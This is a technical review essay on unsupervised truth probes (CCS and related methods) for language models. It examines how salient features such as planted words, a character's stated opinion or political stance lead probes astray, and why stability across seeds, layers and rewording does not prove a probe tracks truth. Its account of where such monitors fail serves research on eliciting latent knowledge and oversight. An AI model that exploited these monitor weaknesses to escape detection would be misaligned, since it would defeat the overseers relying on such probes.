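The third experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's answer to the final question unstated. Each prompt began with three worked examples from DBpedia. In the ordinary version, Alice chose the right topic every time. In the altered version, she gave a wrong answer whenever the text was about a company, and the prompt gave her dislike of capitalism as the reason. Each prompt then presented a new text and two possible topics, and the two halves of the contrast pair ended with Alice choosing different topics.

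Half of the new texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to determine each probe's sign, so that a probe that followed Alice would be wrong about companies and right about everything else. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes did this, and the rest were right about companies too. The two groups differed only in their random starting weights.

The principal-component probe and k-means mostly stayed accurate on companies, but a plot of the activations showed four clusters, which one could split by the correct choice or by Alice's choice. With T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy stayed high on both kinds of text. With T5-11B, CCS was only about 60% accurate on other topics but much better on companies, even with the ordinary prompt. The researchers took this to mean that the probe had mostly learned to recognise companies, a feature that came with the dataset.

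The clearest sign that a probe can follow an unstated opinion therefore comes from one method on one model, and even that result may have a simpler explanation. The final text reports what Alice says, so a wrong answer about a company is the likely continuation of the altered prompt. A probe that detects likely continuations would follow Alice on companies and the truth elsewhere, as those probes did.

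### How salient are combinations?

Training could find a probe for the planted words only because Chinchilla represented their combination (XOR) with the final answer. A sceptic who doubted that models generally represent such combinations tested LLaMA-2-13B and found that linear probes could detect them, even when they seemed to have no use. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a discussion of these tests, includes a report of a tentative attempt to repeat them on another model. Probes for the separate features were over 90% accurate there, but a probe for the combination reached at most 75%. A probe could reach 75% just by detecting whether at least one of the two features is present, which gives the right answer in three of the four possible cases.

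One participant argued that combinations are usually less salient than basic features, perhaps because the model uses less capacity to represent them. Truth in a contrast pair is technically a combination too, so CCS relies on the model representing it as prominently as a basic feature. The model may do this because truth is so useful, but the CCS loss doesn't guarantee it, so the method's success depends on the particular model and data.

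### Competing features in more realistic data

Farquhar and colleagues used fairly artificial prompts and three models that are now old. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues ran related tests on Llama 3.1 8B with no training beyond its initial training on text. They compared CCS and principal-component probes with several ways of prompting the model and with a probe trained on labelled number comparisons.

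Their first task was to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. They then attached an irrelevant feature to one of the two solutions at random:

- A remark that a professor had given the same answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points.
- Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points.
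- Rewriting the solution in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2 points for most methods.

The researchers suggest that the professor's answer reduced accuracy the most because it was the most salient. This is plausible, but they infer the order of salience largely from the reductions themselves. The professor's answer may also have shifted the model's own estimate of the right answer, since in ordinary text a professor's answer is evidence about what is correct. It was uninformative in this dataset, but the model could not infer that from a single prompt. If the estimate moved towards the professor's answer, a probe could have tracked it faithfully and still lost accuracy. The same could be true of Alice, whom the prompt calls an expert. Punctuation and tense are not evidence about mathematics, so they test salience more cleanly, and their effects were small.

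An experiment on political statements gave a stronger result without a planted feature. Canavan and colleagues used comments from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labeled for factual correctness and political stance, which were uncorrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except some ensembles of probes still matched the political labels better.

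An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of these claims are correct. This would make truth less salient, but it would also mean that the failure was partly due to the model. Ignorance is less likely to explain the results of the next test, which used comments from news sites, because a comment's wording usually makes clear whether it is sexually explicit. When the prompt asked about explicitness, every method but one still gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The exception was a prompting method that repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples.

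The probe trained on number comparisons also failed on both datasets, as did asking the model directly without any examples. The preference for salient features is therefore not limited to the CCS loss or to training without labels.

### Questions with no right answer

A dataset can also contain a salient division unrelated to any single question. Canavan and colleagues used the larger Llama 3.1 70B and a dataset that mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about how things ought to be. A good truth probe would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to the political claims.

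They measured this by asking how much of the total variance in the scores came from differences among the mathematics solutions. Each kind of text made up half of the mixture. If V is the variance of the mathematics scores, W is the variance of the political scores and d is the distance between the two averages, the share is

½V / (½V + ½W + ¼d²)

The share approaches 1 as the political scores all get closer to the average mathematics score, and it is 0.5 if both sets of scores have the same distribution. If each set has a variance of 1 but the averages are 4 apart, the share is 0.5 divided by 5, or 0.1. A probe that gives one kind of text high scores and the other low scores therefore has a very low share.

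This happened with CCS, whose scores separated the examples by source. No method without labels for this task reached a share of 0.6, though some ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time. In a summary of the same work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that the method that feeds the model's answers back to it ended up marking all politically liberal claims as correct.

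Few people would mix school mathematics with political opinion in practice, and the researchers acknowledge that the unrealistically large difference between the two caused some of the failures. But the test shows that a probe can be confident without tracking which answer is true. CCS is especially prone to this because its loss rewards confidence on every pair, including pairs where neither answer is true.

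### How imbalance makes truth less salient

Salience also depends on the share of answers in a dataset that are yes. In the earlier made-up example, a true text adds 1 to the activation and a false text subtracts 1. If the answer is yes for a share q of the questions, this contribution averages 2q − 1 over the "Yes" texts. Normalisation subtracts the average, which leaves 2 − 2q for a question whose answer is yes and −2q for one whose answer is no. The variance of these numbers is 4q(1 − q).

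The truth feature's variance is 1 when yes and no answers are equally common. It falls to 0.36 when 90% of the answers are yes, to about 0.04 at 99% and to 0 at 100%. A competing feature that stays evenly split keeps all its variance. If it starts with half as much variance as truth, its variance will exceed truth's once more than about 85% of the answers are yes. So an unbalanced dataset can change which feature training tends to find, even though the model represents each statement as before.

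This explanation can't be complete, because CCS did no worse on mathematics solutions after training on incorrect ones alone. Canavan and colleagues found the same for the principal-component probe. The reason may be that incorrect solutions vary more in how wrong they look. If the model rates some of them as likely to be correct, its estimates of truth still vary across the set, and normalisation doesn't remove that variation.

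### When truth wins

Training finds truth most reliably when the data contain few other features that could split the pairs, as with short statements about cities, translations or the sizes of numbers. *How High Is 0.6?* found that wording alone predicts truth at close to chance on most datasets of this kind, so CCS's near-perfect accuracy on them is unlikely to come from word choice.

CCS's high accuracy on reviews is harder to interpret. The right answer for a review is its sentiment, and sentiment was salient enough on COPA that training found it instead of the right answer. A probe could be accurate on reviews, then, because sentiment is salient. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, which reported the 2023 experiments with untrained probes, offers some evidence against this. A single CCS probe trained on several datasets was about as accurate as separate probes, so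 it must have used something the datasets share, though this needn't be what the model represents as true.

The same experiments suggest that this shared feature succeeds because it is salient. Untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. One of the researchers behind CCS took this as further evidence that accurate directions can be very salient, but also noted that going from 75% to 95% cuts errors to a fifth, so training still contributes a good deal.

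The trained probes' accuracy did not come from low loss. On new questions, their loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. For example, outputs of 0.99 for the "yes" text and 0.6 for the "no" text are badly inconsistent and have a loss of about 0.71, but averaging 0.99 with 1 − 0.6 gives 0.695, which still means yes. A probe can therefore get most questions right while often failing the consistency test that was supposed to identify the truth.

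### Why benchmarks flatter these methods

Standard benchmarks tend to provide the conditions under which training finds truth rather than some other feature. Canavan and colleagues note that these benchmarks often have no feature more salient than truth, contain equal numbers of true and false examples, and include only questions to which the model can give a definite answer. Benchmark builders usually try to ensure all this because it makes the scores easier to interpret, but no one has done the same for questions that no person can answer.

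Researchers then narrow the selection further. The 2023 experiments kept only datasets that a probe trained with labels could solve. Farquhar and colleagues left out some of the original datasets because CCS had done poorly on them, and Schouten and Bloem compared the two loss terms only where CCS performed well. These choices make sense for studying how the method works, but they make high accuracy look more typical than it is. At the answer word, Schouten and Bloem's CCS probes averaged only 59% accuracy on COPA and 54% on RTE, a dataset about whether one text follows from another.

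Researchers can use a benchmark's labels to check whether a probe has found the wrong feature, but the applications that motivate these methods have no labels. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using a probe to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the probe tracked the wrong feature, its answers could look just as confident and consistent, and people might not discover the mistake until it had done serious harm.

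## What stability can show: results from clustering

Even without labels, we can check whether a procedure gives the same answers twice. If small changes to the data lead it to sort the questions differently, some of its answers must be wrong. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues, 2020) traces this kind of check back to 1973. Clustering researchers use it mostly to choose how many groups to divide their data into. They have also proved that a stable result implies less than one might hope.

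### Measuring instability

Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, defines the instability of a procedure as the expected distance between two groupings that it makes from different samples of the same source:

instability = E[d(C, C′)]

Here C and C′ are the two groupings, d is a distance between groupings, and E is the average over all pairs of samples.

The distance has to ignore the names of the groups, which are arbitrary. The minimal matching distance does this by pairing the groups in C with the groups in C′ in the way that leaves the fewest items in disagreement. The distance is the share of items that still disagree. With two groups, there are only two possible pairings, so the distance never exceeds 0.5. If two probes disagree on 30% of the questions, their distance is 0.3. If they disagree on 90%, swapping one probe's labels reduces the disagreement to 10%, so their distance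 is 0.1. The distance between a probe and its exact reverse is zero, so stability can't resolve sign ambiguity.

In practice there is usually only one dataset, and researchers have to imitate new samples:

1. Make several altered copies of the data, for example by drawing random subsets or adding a little noise.
2. Run the procedure on each copy.
3. For each pair of copies, compute the distance between the groupings on the items they share.
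4. Average these distances.
5. Divide the average by the result of the same steps on data without any groups.

A large alteration to the data can destroy the groups, while a tiny one makes every procedure look stable. Researchers can also test a truth probe's stability by changing the seed or the wording of the questions.

The last step, normalisation, is needed because instability tends to rise with the number of groups even when the data have no structure. One way to get structureless data is to shuffle the values in each dimension separately across the items. Von Luxburg adds, from experience rather than a thorough study, that this normalisation often has no effect.

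When two probes disagree on a question, one of them must be wrong, so a procedure's average error rate is at least half its instability. If the instability is 0.25, for example, runs get at least 12.5% of the questions wrong on average. Low instability doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because every run could make the same mistakes.

### A unique optimum is enough

In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) studied how instability changes as the samples grow, for an idealised procedure that always finds the grouping with the best score on its sample. Instability falls to zero if a single grouping has the best score on the source as a whole, but stays above zero if several tie for best. Both results hold whether or not any of these groupings is the right one.

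The first half follows because, with a large sample, the grouping that the procedure picks is very likely to score close to the optimum on the source too. If the optimum is unique, any grouping that scores almost as well must be within a small distance η of it. Two samples then give groupings within 2η of each other, unless one sample is unrepresentative. If each sample is unrepresentative with probability δ, the instability is at most 2(η + δ), and we can make η and δ as small as we like by taking larger samples.

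Three equal clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle illustrate the second half. A procedure that makes two groups must merge two of the clusters, and all three choices are equally good. Chance variation makes one choice slightly better in each sample, but not always the same one. Two samples lead to different choices two-thirds of the time, and two different choices group a third of the items differently. The instability is therefore 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22, however large the samples are.

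Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved this half only for ties that come from a symmetry, as in the triangle, and conjectured that it holds for other ties. Ben-David, Pál and Simon (2007), in *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, then proved it for k-means with any kind of tie, provided the data can take only finitely many values. Small changes are enough to break a tie. According to Rakhlin and Caponnetto (2006), in *Stability of K-Means Clustering*, clustering goes from stable to unstable when roughly √n of the n items change, on the order of 100 out of 10,000.

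Whether two clusterings tie for best has little to do with the right number of groups. In an example from the 2006 paper, the data form two equal blocks on a line, one from 0 to 4 and the other from 12 to 16. To produce three groups, k-means has to cut one block in half. Cutting either block is equally good, so the result is unstable. But if the second block contains slightly more than half of the data, cutting that block is better, and three groups become stable even though the data still naturally form two.

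Exact ties are rare in real data, so with enough data the idealised procedure should look stable for almost any number of groups. Ben-David, Pál and Simon suggest that stability tests may work in practice partly because samples are small, and that larger samples could make them fail.

The theorem applies beyond k-means to any score for which the best grouping on a sample approaches the best grouping on the source. A probe can be perfectly repeatable and still wrong. On COPA, Schouten and Bloem's calculation returns the same sentiment direction every time it is run on the same data.

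### Jitter and jumps

A grouping can change in two ways, which von Luxburg calls jittering and jumping. In jittering, the procedure finds essentially the same solution each time, but the boundary between the groups moves slightly and some borderline items change sides. In jumping, it finds a different solution and many items change sides together.

Jitter shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. Multiplying it by √n cancels the shrinkage and leaves a quantity that can vary with the number of groups. *Stability and Model Selection in K-Means Clustering* (2010) derives the exact distribution of this quantity for large samples. Stability scores can therefore still differ when every solution is unique, but the differences then reflect how many items lie near the boundaries between groups.

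Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that instability is low when few items lie in a narrow strip around the boundary of the best grouping. They also found counterexamples to the converse, in which a stable boundary runs through a dense region. This can happen when sampling moves the centres parallel to the boundary without moving the boundary itself. Von Luxburg considers such cases artificial and expects them to be rare in practice.

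### What real k-means adds

The idealised procedure can jump only when there is a tie. Real k-means jumps more often because it starts from random centres and can stop at a solution that is not the best. Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, used this weakness to defend stability as a way to choose the number of groups.

They argue that if the clusters are well separated and each contains at least one starting centre, the centres tend to stay in the clusters where they began. With as many centres as clusters, each cluster has one centre, so the result is stable. With one extra centre, one cluster gets two and is split. Which cluster is split depends on the random start, so the result varies between runs.

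Bubeck and colleagues proved this for two bell-shaped clusters on a line, assuming unlimited data. In one case, the smaller cluster had 20% of the data and the cluster means were 7 standard deviations apart. Two centres that started one near each mean, within 2.5 standard deviations of it, stayed within that range. For three centres, they put the means 14.5 standard deviations apart and assumed the extra centre was equally likely to start in either cluster. K-means then split each cluster about half the time.

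So jumps can reveal that there are too many groups if the starting centres are spread across the clusters and vary from run to run. Mourer and colleagues point out that people usually run k-means many times and keep the best result, which removes most of the jumps. Burns and colleagues did much the same with CCS, keeping the run with the lowest loss out of ten.

The argument fails when there are too few groups, because some clusters have no centre and the centres move between clusters. Von Luxburg gives an example of three round clusters centred at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7). When the clusters are equally large, k-means with two centres nearly always merges the top two. When the top right cluster has 60% of the data and the others have 20% each, it sometimes merges the two on the left instead.

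The k-means scores help explain the difference. Merging two clusters that contain shares a and b of the data, with centres a distance D apart, adds abD²/(a + b) to the average squared distance from the centres. For the equal clusters, merging the top two adds 16.7 and merging the left two adds 32.7. For the unequal clusters, the same merges add 15 and 19.6, so the second-best solution scores closer to the best. Two groups are too few in both cases, but only the unequal case shows any sign of it.

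### Two groups for four clusters

Stability scores were a way to choose the number of groups, but a truth probe always makes two. If the data contain truth and an independent competing feature, such as Alice's opinion of a film, there are four natural clusters, one for each combination of the two. Two groups are then too few, and stability is unreliable when there are too few groups. Von Luxburg introduces the subject with a similar picture of four clusters in a square, which one can cut in two horizontally or vertically.

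Suppose that the four clusters are equally large and that each run splits them perfectly, either by opinion or by truth. Let p be the share of runs that split by opinion. Two runs make different splits with probability 2p(1 − p), and the two splits disagree about half of the items, so

instability = 2p(1 − p) × ½ = p(1 − p)

The table also gives the runs' average accuracy at distinguishing true from false, assuming someone has already chosen the right sign for each run.

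| Runs that split by opinion | Instability | Average accuracy on truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 97.5% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 75% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 52.5% |
| 100% | 0 | 50% |

The scores are the same at 5% and 95%, so a procedure that almost always finds the wrong feature looks just as stable as one that almost always finds the truth. It can even look more stable than a procedure that always finds the truth, if jitter makes any two runs of that second procedure disagree on 6% of the questions, which gives it an instability of 0.06. Selecting the more stable procedure would then mean selecting the one that usually returns Alice's opinion.

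The individual distances between runs are more useful than their average. If runs differ only by jitter, every pair differs by about 0.06. If 95% of runs follow the opinion, about 90% of pairs agree completely and the rest differ by 0.5, which shows that there is a second solution. A small set of runs can miss the rare solution, since the chance that at least one run splits by truth is only 40% with ten runs, compared with 92% with 50. Rerunning a procedure can add candidate probes, but it doesn't identify the right one.

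A lopsided result like this is likely when one feature is more salient. In the earlier example, items were at 1 or −1 along the truth direction and at 3 or −3 along the opinion direction. If the clusters are tight, splitting by opinion leaves an average squared distance to the cluster centre of about 1, while splitting by truth leaves about 9. The opinion split is the unique optimum, so the idealised version of k-means always returns it given enough data.

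Real k-means would sometimes return the truth split. Suppose its two starting centres are items from different clusters. A third of the time, those clusters differ only in truth, and k-means settles on the truth split. Otherwise they differ in opinion, or in both, and it settles on the opinion split. Single runs would therefore have an instability of 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22, which is a clear sign of a second solution. Keeping the best of ten runs improves the score but removes almost all of this evidence, because k-means then returns the truth split only when all ten runs find it, about once in 59,000 attempts.

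### Looking inside the groups

A grouping can be stable even when it has too few groups, so Mourer and colleagues also require that no group have a stable split of its own. Their score, Stadion, is the stability of the grouping minus the average stability of the splits found within its groups, with larger groups counting for more. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

They tested Stadion on 73 artificial datasets that the clustering methods could group well. With k-means, different versions of Stadion found the right number of clusters on 48 to 56 of them, compared with 45 and 20 for two earlier methods based on resampling. Suitable real datasets were harder to find because their features seldom formed clusters that matched the labels, and the researchers had to preprocess most of the datasets until they did. Truth is also a label that people assign, so it may not match a natural cluster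 in the activations.

In the example with Alice, Stadion should give a low score to both the split by truth and the split by her opinion, because each resulting group can still be stably split by the other property. Four groups should score much better, which would be a useful warning that a two-way split leaves something out. But four equal clusters can be joined into two pairs in three ways (by truth, by opinion, or by whether the two agree), and Stadion gives no reason to prefer one of them.

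Stadion also differs from many earlier methods by adding noise to the data instead of resampling it. Mourer and colleagues illustrate why this matters with two elongated clusters, each containing points whose two measurements are correlated. K-means with two groups separates the clusters almost perfectly, and using more groups splits them. Yet one resampling method selected four groups and another selected six, regardless of how the researchers initialized k-means. Stadion selected two with added noise, but failed when they used resampling instead.

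Their explanation fits the uniqueness theorem. Each number of groups had one best solution, so there were no jumps, and resampling barely moved the boundaries. But noise moved the points, and where a boundary ran through the dense middle of a cloud, even a little noise pushed many of them across it.

Adding noise also introduces a bias, because it is more likely to blur clusters that are close together. For truth probes, this bias favours salient features. In the example with Alice, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction moves about 16% of items across the boundary between true and false, but only about 0.1% across the boundary between her two opinions. The opinion split would therefore look far more stable than the truth split. Mourer and colleagues acknowledge that the noise level partly defines what counts as a cluster, so they test a range of levels.

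### Stable groups in structureless data

Stability doesn't guarantee that the data contain clusters. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál point out that if data are spread evenly over an interval, the best k-means solution for any k is to cut the interval into k equal pieces. This solution is unique, so k-means is stable for every k, even though the data have no clusters.

Consensus clustering, a method popular in cancer research, has the same problem in practice. Despite its name, it usually measures the stability of a single clustering method, by clustering many random subsets of the data and recording how often each pair of items ends up in the same group. Rates close to 0 or 1 suggest stable groups. But in simulations with 100 points arranged in a slightly irregular square grid, it finds four strongly stable groups, probably because the corners anchor them. It can also find clear groups in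 simulated gene data with realistic correlations between genes but no clusters.

Correlations matter because they stretch the data in some directions. Suppose two measurements, each with a variance of 1, have a correlation of 0.9, and the points form a single bell-shaped cloud. The variance is 1.9 along one diagonal and 0.1 along the other. When k-means is set to find two groups, it cuts across the long diagonal, and with enough data it does so every time. A probe could find a stable split in activations for the same reason, even if the activations formed one continuous cloud.

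Normalisation detects this only if the comparison data have the same shape. Shuffling each measurement separately removes the correlation and leaves a round cloud, where cuts in all directions are equally good and the result is unstable. Dividing the original cloud's instability by this high value makes the cloud appear to have two real groups. A fairer comparison uses simulated data with the same correlations but no clusters. In this example, it would show that the original split is no more stable than expected from the cloud's shape.

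## How stable truth probes are

Researchers can check a truth probe's stability by retraining it from a new seed, rewording the questions, reading another layer or switching to other kinds of statements. A probe can pass one check and fail another. For probes trained without labels, the best evidence is about seeds. Most studies of layers and rewording used labels, so they provide only limited evidence about CCS.

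### Seeds

Schouten and Bloem trained CCS on Llama-2-7B from 30 random starts for each of nine datasets. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation, in percent, for six of these datasets. EntailmentBank consists of statements from school science.

| Dataset | At the answer word | At the full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
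| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

Similar accuracy implies similar answers only when the accuracy is high. The city probes are stable, because two probes that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of the statements. The COPA probes at the full stop also have a small spread in accuracy, but this is much weaker evidence of stability. If thirty probes gave random answers to 400 two-choice questions, their accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and any two of them would disagree on about half the questions.

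A mean and standard deviation also can't distinguish a smooth spread of scores from separate clusters. The SNLI result at the answer word, 71 ± 14, could come from a smooth spread with about two-thirds of the runs between 57% and 85%, or from 15 runs at 57% and 15 at 85%.

Schouten and Bloem also report the lowest, median and highest accuracy over 30 seeds, apparently from a separate set of runs. For SNLI at the answer word, these are 49%, 86% and 90%, so at least half the probes scored within four points of one another, while at least one did no better than guessing. For EntailmentBank at the full stop, the figures are 48%, 93% and 94%. In both cases, accuracy seems to vary between seeds in large jumps rather than small fluctuations.

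These accuracies require labels, but we can look for jumps without any by clustering the probes according to their answers:

1. Record each probe's answers to the same new questions.
2. For each pair of probes, compute the minimal matching distance between their answers.
3. Group the probes that lie close together.

Thirty probes give 435 pairs to compare. Jitter produces one tight group, and jumps produce several groups with wide gaps between them. Probes that fit only noise produce no groups, because nearly all the distances between them are close to 0.5. Keeping only the run with the lowest loss hides these differences, but *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, still selects its CCS probe this way from ten runs.

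### Similar directions

Seeds can also be compared by measuring the angle between their probes' directions. In the 2023 experiments with untrained probes, the researcher ran CCS from ten seeds on each dataset and found that it always returned roughly the same direction, at least where accuracy was high. The researcher considered even a cosine similarity of 0.4 quite large. The cosine similarity between random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.03 in UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions and 0.016 in GPT-J's 4,096, so 0.4 is very unlikely to be chance.

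The cosine similarity between two probes' directions is a poor guide to how often their answers agree. A cosine of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees. If the activations varied equally in every direction, two probes at that angle would disagree on 66/180 of the questions, or about 37%. But if the directions differed only in what was left over from their random starts, and the activations didn't vary along those leftovers, the two probes would give identical answers, even if the part they shared made up only 40% of each direction's squared length. We have to compare the answers to find out which case applies.

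Ordinary reruns also gave little sign of the 20 accurate directions at right angles to one another that the same experiments found. Agreement between seeds therefore shows which directions training tends to find, but many other probes may work equally well.

A method with no random start doesn't vary between seeds, but this doesn't make the probe it finds any better. Schouten and Bloem's matrix calculation performed between the worst and best CCS runs on the datasets where CCS varied most. These tend to be datasets where several directions score almost equally well.

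### Wording

Farquhar and colleagues tested how much prompt wording matters, using TruthfulQA with no planted feature. In the plain prompt, they gave a question and an answer, then asked whether the answer was true or false. In the second, they began with instructions to read each question literally and not to fall for common myths. In the third, they described the same instructions as having been given to a Professor Smith.

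On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, especially the principal-component probe and k-means, were less accurate with the plain prompt than with the other two. The differences were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance with every prompt. The researchers argue that instructions to read a question literally shouldn't affect a probe that detects truth.

A probe may do worse with a plain prompt because the search failed to find truth, or because the instructions in the other prompt changed what the model computes. TruthfulQA is full of popular misconceptions, and a warning about myths could lead the model to represent the same answer differently. Truth might then be harder to find with the plain prompt, even with a perfect search. Training a probe with labels on each prompt could help to separate the two explanations. Farquhar and colleagues trained such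 probes and found that they worked well in all their experiments, but they report accuracy on the training data, where a probe with thousands of weights can do well by memorising the labels.

Without labels, a researcher would see only that different prompts led to different answers. This shows that the probes don't all reliably track the same feature, but it doesn't show which prompt to trust. Training on several wordings together doesn't easily solve this. Farquhar and colleagues found that it had no major effect compared with using a single wording, and on IMDb with Chinchilla, results varied more between seeds when they used several wordings.

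### Layers

A truth probe that gives repeatable results at one layer may perform differently at another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports CCS accuracies on school mathematics and TruthfulQA with error margins of no more than a few tenths of a percentage point. But both results come from the best layer, which can't be identified without labels, and accuracy varied significantly between layers. On a third task, judging which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, even the best layer reached only 53%.

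Comparing layers can expose some competing features. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes with labels at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured how often a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. On this measure, 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one.

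Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 1 on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 because they had learned whether the claim would be true without the "not". By the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements worked on both kinds.

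A comparison between an early and a middle layer would therefore reveal the competing feature, provided that the test included negated statements.

A probe that predicts Alice's opinion is harder to detect this way. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated that experiment at other layers of Chinchilla, the probes at every layer they tested predicted her opinion, so someone who took agreement across layers as a sign of truth would have become more confident in the wrong probe.

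### Rephrasing

An old probe may fail on reworded statements for two reasons. The model may represent the new statements less clearly, or it may represent them just as clearly along a different direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, isolated the first by training new probes, with labels, on each altered set of statements. They tested ten models from four families.

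The probes separated true from false almost perfectly on simple statements in their original form. Typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and machine translation into French or Spanish all reduced the separation. Negation did not reduce it for the non-linear probe, which suggests that older probes had trouble with "not" because of the probes themselves, not the model's activations. The decline was no less steep when the test included only questions the model answered correctly. With the non-linear probe, the decline was steepest in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B.

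Some of these alterations may have damaged the statements, because a machine translation can be wrong and enough typos can make a name unreadable. But changing the word order leaves a statement's meaning intact, and it also made true and false statements harder to separate.

### Other instructions and topics

Poulis and colleagues studied the second failure, in which the direction that represents truth changes. They compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles. Probes with different directions can still give the same answers, but those trained on bare statements did much worse at some layers when the question was added. Probes trained with differently worded instructions pointed in very similar directions.

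A probe can also fail on a harder version of its training task. One task stated how many of two listed cities were in a given country, and another did the same with five cities. A probe trained on the two-city task scored only 0.57 on the five-city task. A probe trained on the five-city task itself scored 0.82, so the first probe missed information that was present.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, using 16 open models and statements about places, medicine and the meanings of words. Common probes did not yield a reliable direction that transferred between settings, and in some cases they did worse than asking the model directly.

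Their datasets also include statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." These are a problem for stability tests because a truth probe has nothing to detect in them, so its answers may change with every rerun. If a quarter of the statements are like this and the probe answers them at random, two runs will disagree on about an eighth of all the statements, even if they agree on every statement that is true or false. A probe that detects the word "not" would still give these statements the same answers on every run, because each one either contains the word or doesn't.

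### When truth fails the test

The probes in these studies were trained with labels, so the results give some idea of how unstable a real truth feature can be. Suppose typos lower a labelled probe's accuracy from 96% to 80%. Its answers to the clean and altered versions must then differ on at least 16% of the questions. A rule that rejected every probe with more than 10% disagreement would reject this one but might accept a probe that detects a plainly stated opinion.

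Training a probe without labels adds a source of instability, because changing the text can lead the probe to learn a different feature. If its answers change after a rewording, we don't know whether it has switched features or whether the model's representation of truth has become less clear. A labelled probe on similar questions could show how much answers change when the probe is still tracking truth. Without that comparison, any threshold for acceptable instability is partly a guess.

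### Seed agreement in image models

In the neighbouring field of disentangled representation learning, researchers have tested seed agreement as a way to select models without labels. They train networks to compress images into a few numbers, and call the result disentangled if each number describes one property, such as an object's shape, size or position. As with truth probes, many solutions fit the data equally well, and checking which one a network has learned normally requires labels.

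A simple case shows where the ambiguity comes from. Let a and b be two independent properties, each following a bell curve with the same variance. Define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the variances of a and b, which is zero. Since u and v are also jointly normal, they are independent and have the same distribution as a and b, yet each one mixes the two properties. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any set of independent properties with a continuous distribution has infinitely many such mixtures. Images alone can't show which version is right, so success depends on which one the training method favours.

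They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven datasets and 50 seeds for each setting. The choice of method and the strength of its main setting together explained 59% of the variance in how disentangled the models were, and the seed accounted for the rest. Models with a bad setting often beat models with a good one because they had a better seed. None of the label-free scores they tried, such as how well a model reconstructed its images, reliably identified the good runs. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) also found large differences between seeds, with one method's scores on simple shapes ranging from 0.157 to 0.471.

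Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed training several models with the same settings but different seeds and comparing them with one another. They assumed that disentangled models are all alike and that entangled models differ from one another. Their method matches the numbers in one model to those in another, ignoring their order and sign. A model scores well if its numbers match cleanly with those of most other models.

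The test covered 5,400 models. On the two datasets with known properties, the rank correlation between seed-agreement scores and label-based scores averaged 0.54, or 0.60 for comparisons across settings. Different label-based scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so seed agreement did nearly as well as could be expected. Even five comparisons per model gave useful results.

The method works because good models agree with one another. According to the theory that Duan and colleagues rely on, training separates properties by how much each one changes the image, so successful runs converge on the same solution. They acknowledge that this may not hold for other kinds of model. They also warn of a "herd effect", in which a model's score depends on the other models it is compared with, so the method can't identify a single good model among many bad ones.

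The assumption that wrong solutions differ from one another is false for truth probes. A salient competing feature can lead many seeds to the same wrong answers, just as a salient property leads image models to the same right ones. When Chinchilla's prompts ended in "Banana" or "Shed", many CCS probes identified the word perfectly, so they agreed with one another on every review. If the other probes' answers differed widely, ranking probes by average agreement would have put the word detectors first.

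### From stable to true

The argument that a stable probe must be detecting truth can be set out in steps:

1. The probe gives the same answers after every change we have tried.
2. It therefore tracks something that those changes leave alone.
3. Truth is the only feature in the data that they leave alone.
4. The probe therefore tracks truth.

The second step is reasonable. The third is an assumption about the data, and it fails in the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, where probes trained with different seeds and methods, and on different layers, all tracked her opinion. Their agreement correctly ruled out noise, but a unique best solution is stable even when it is wrong.

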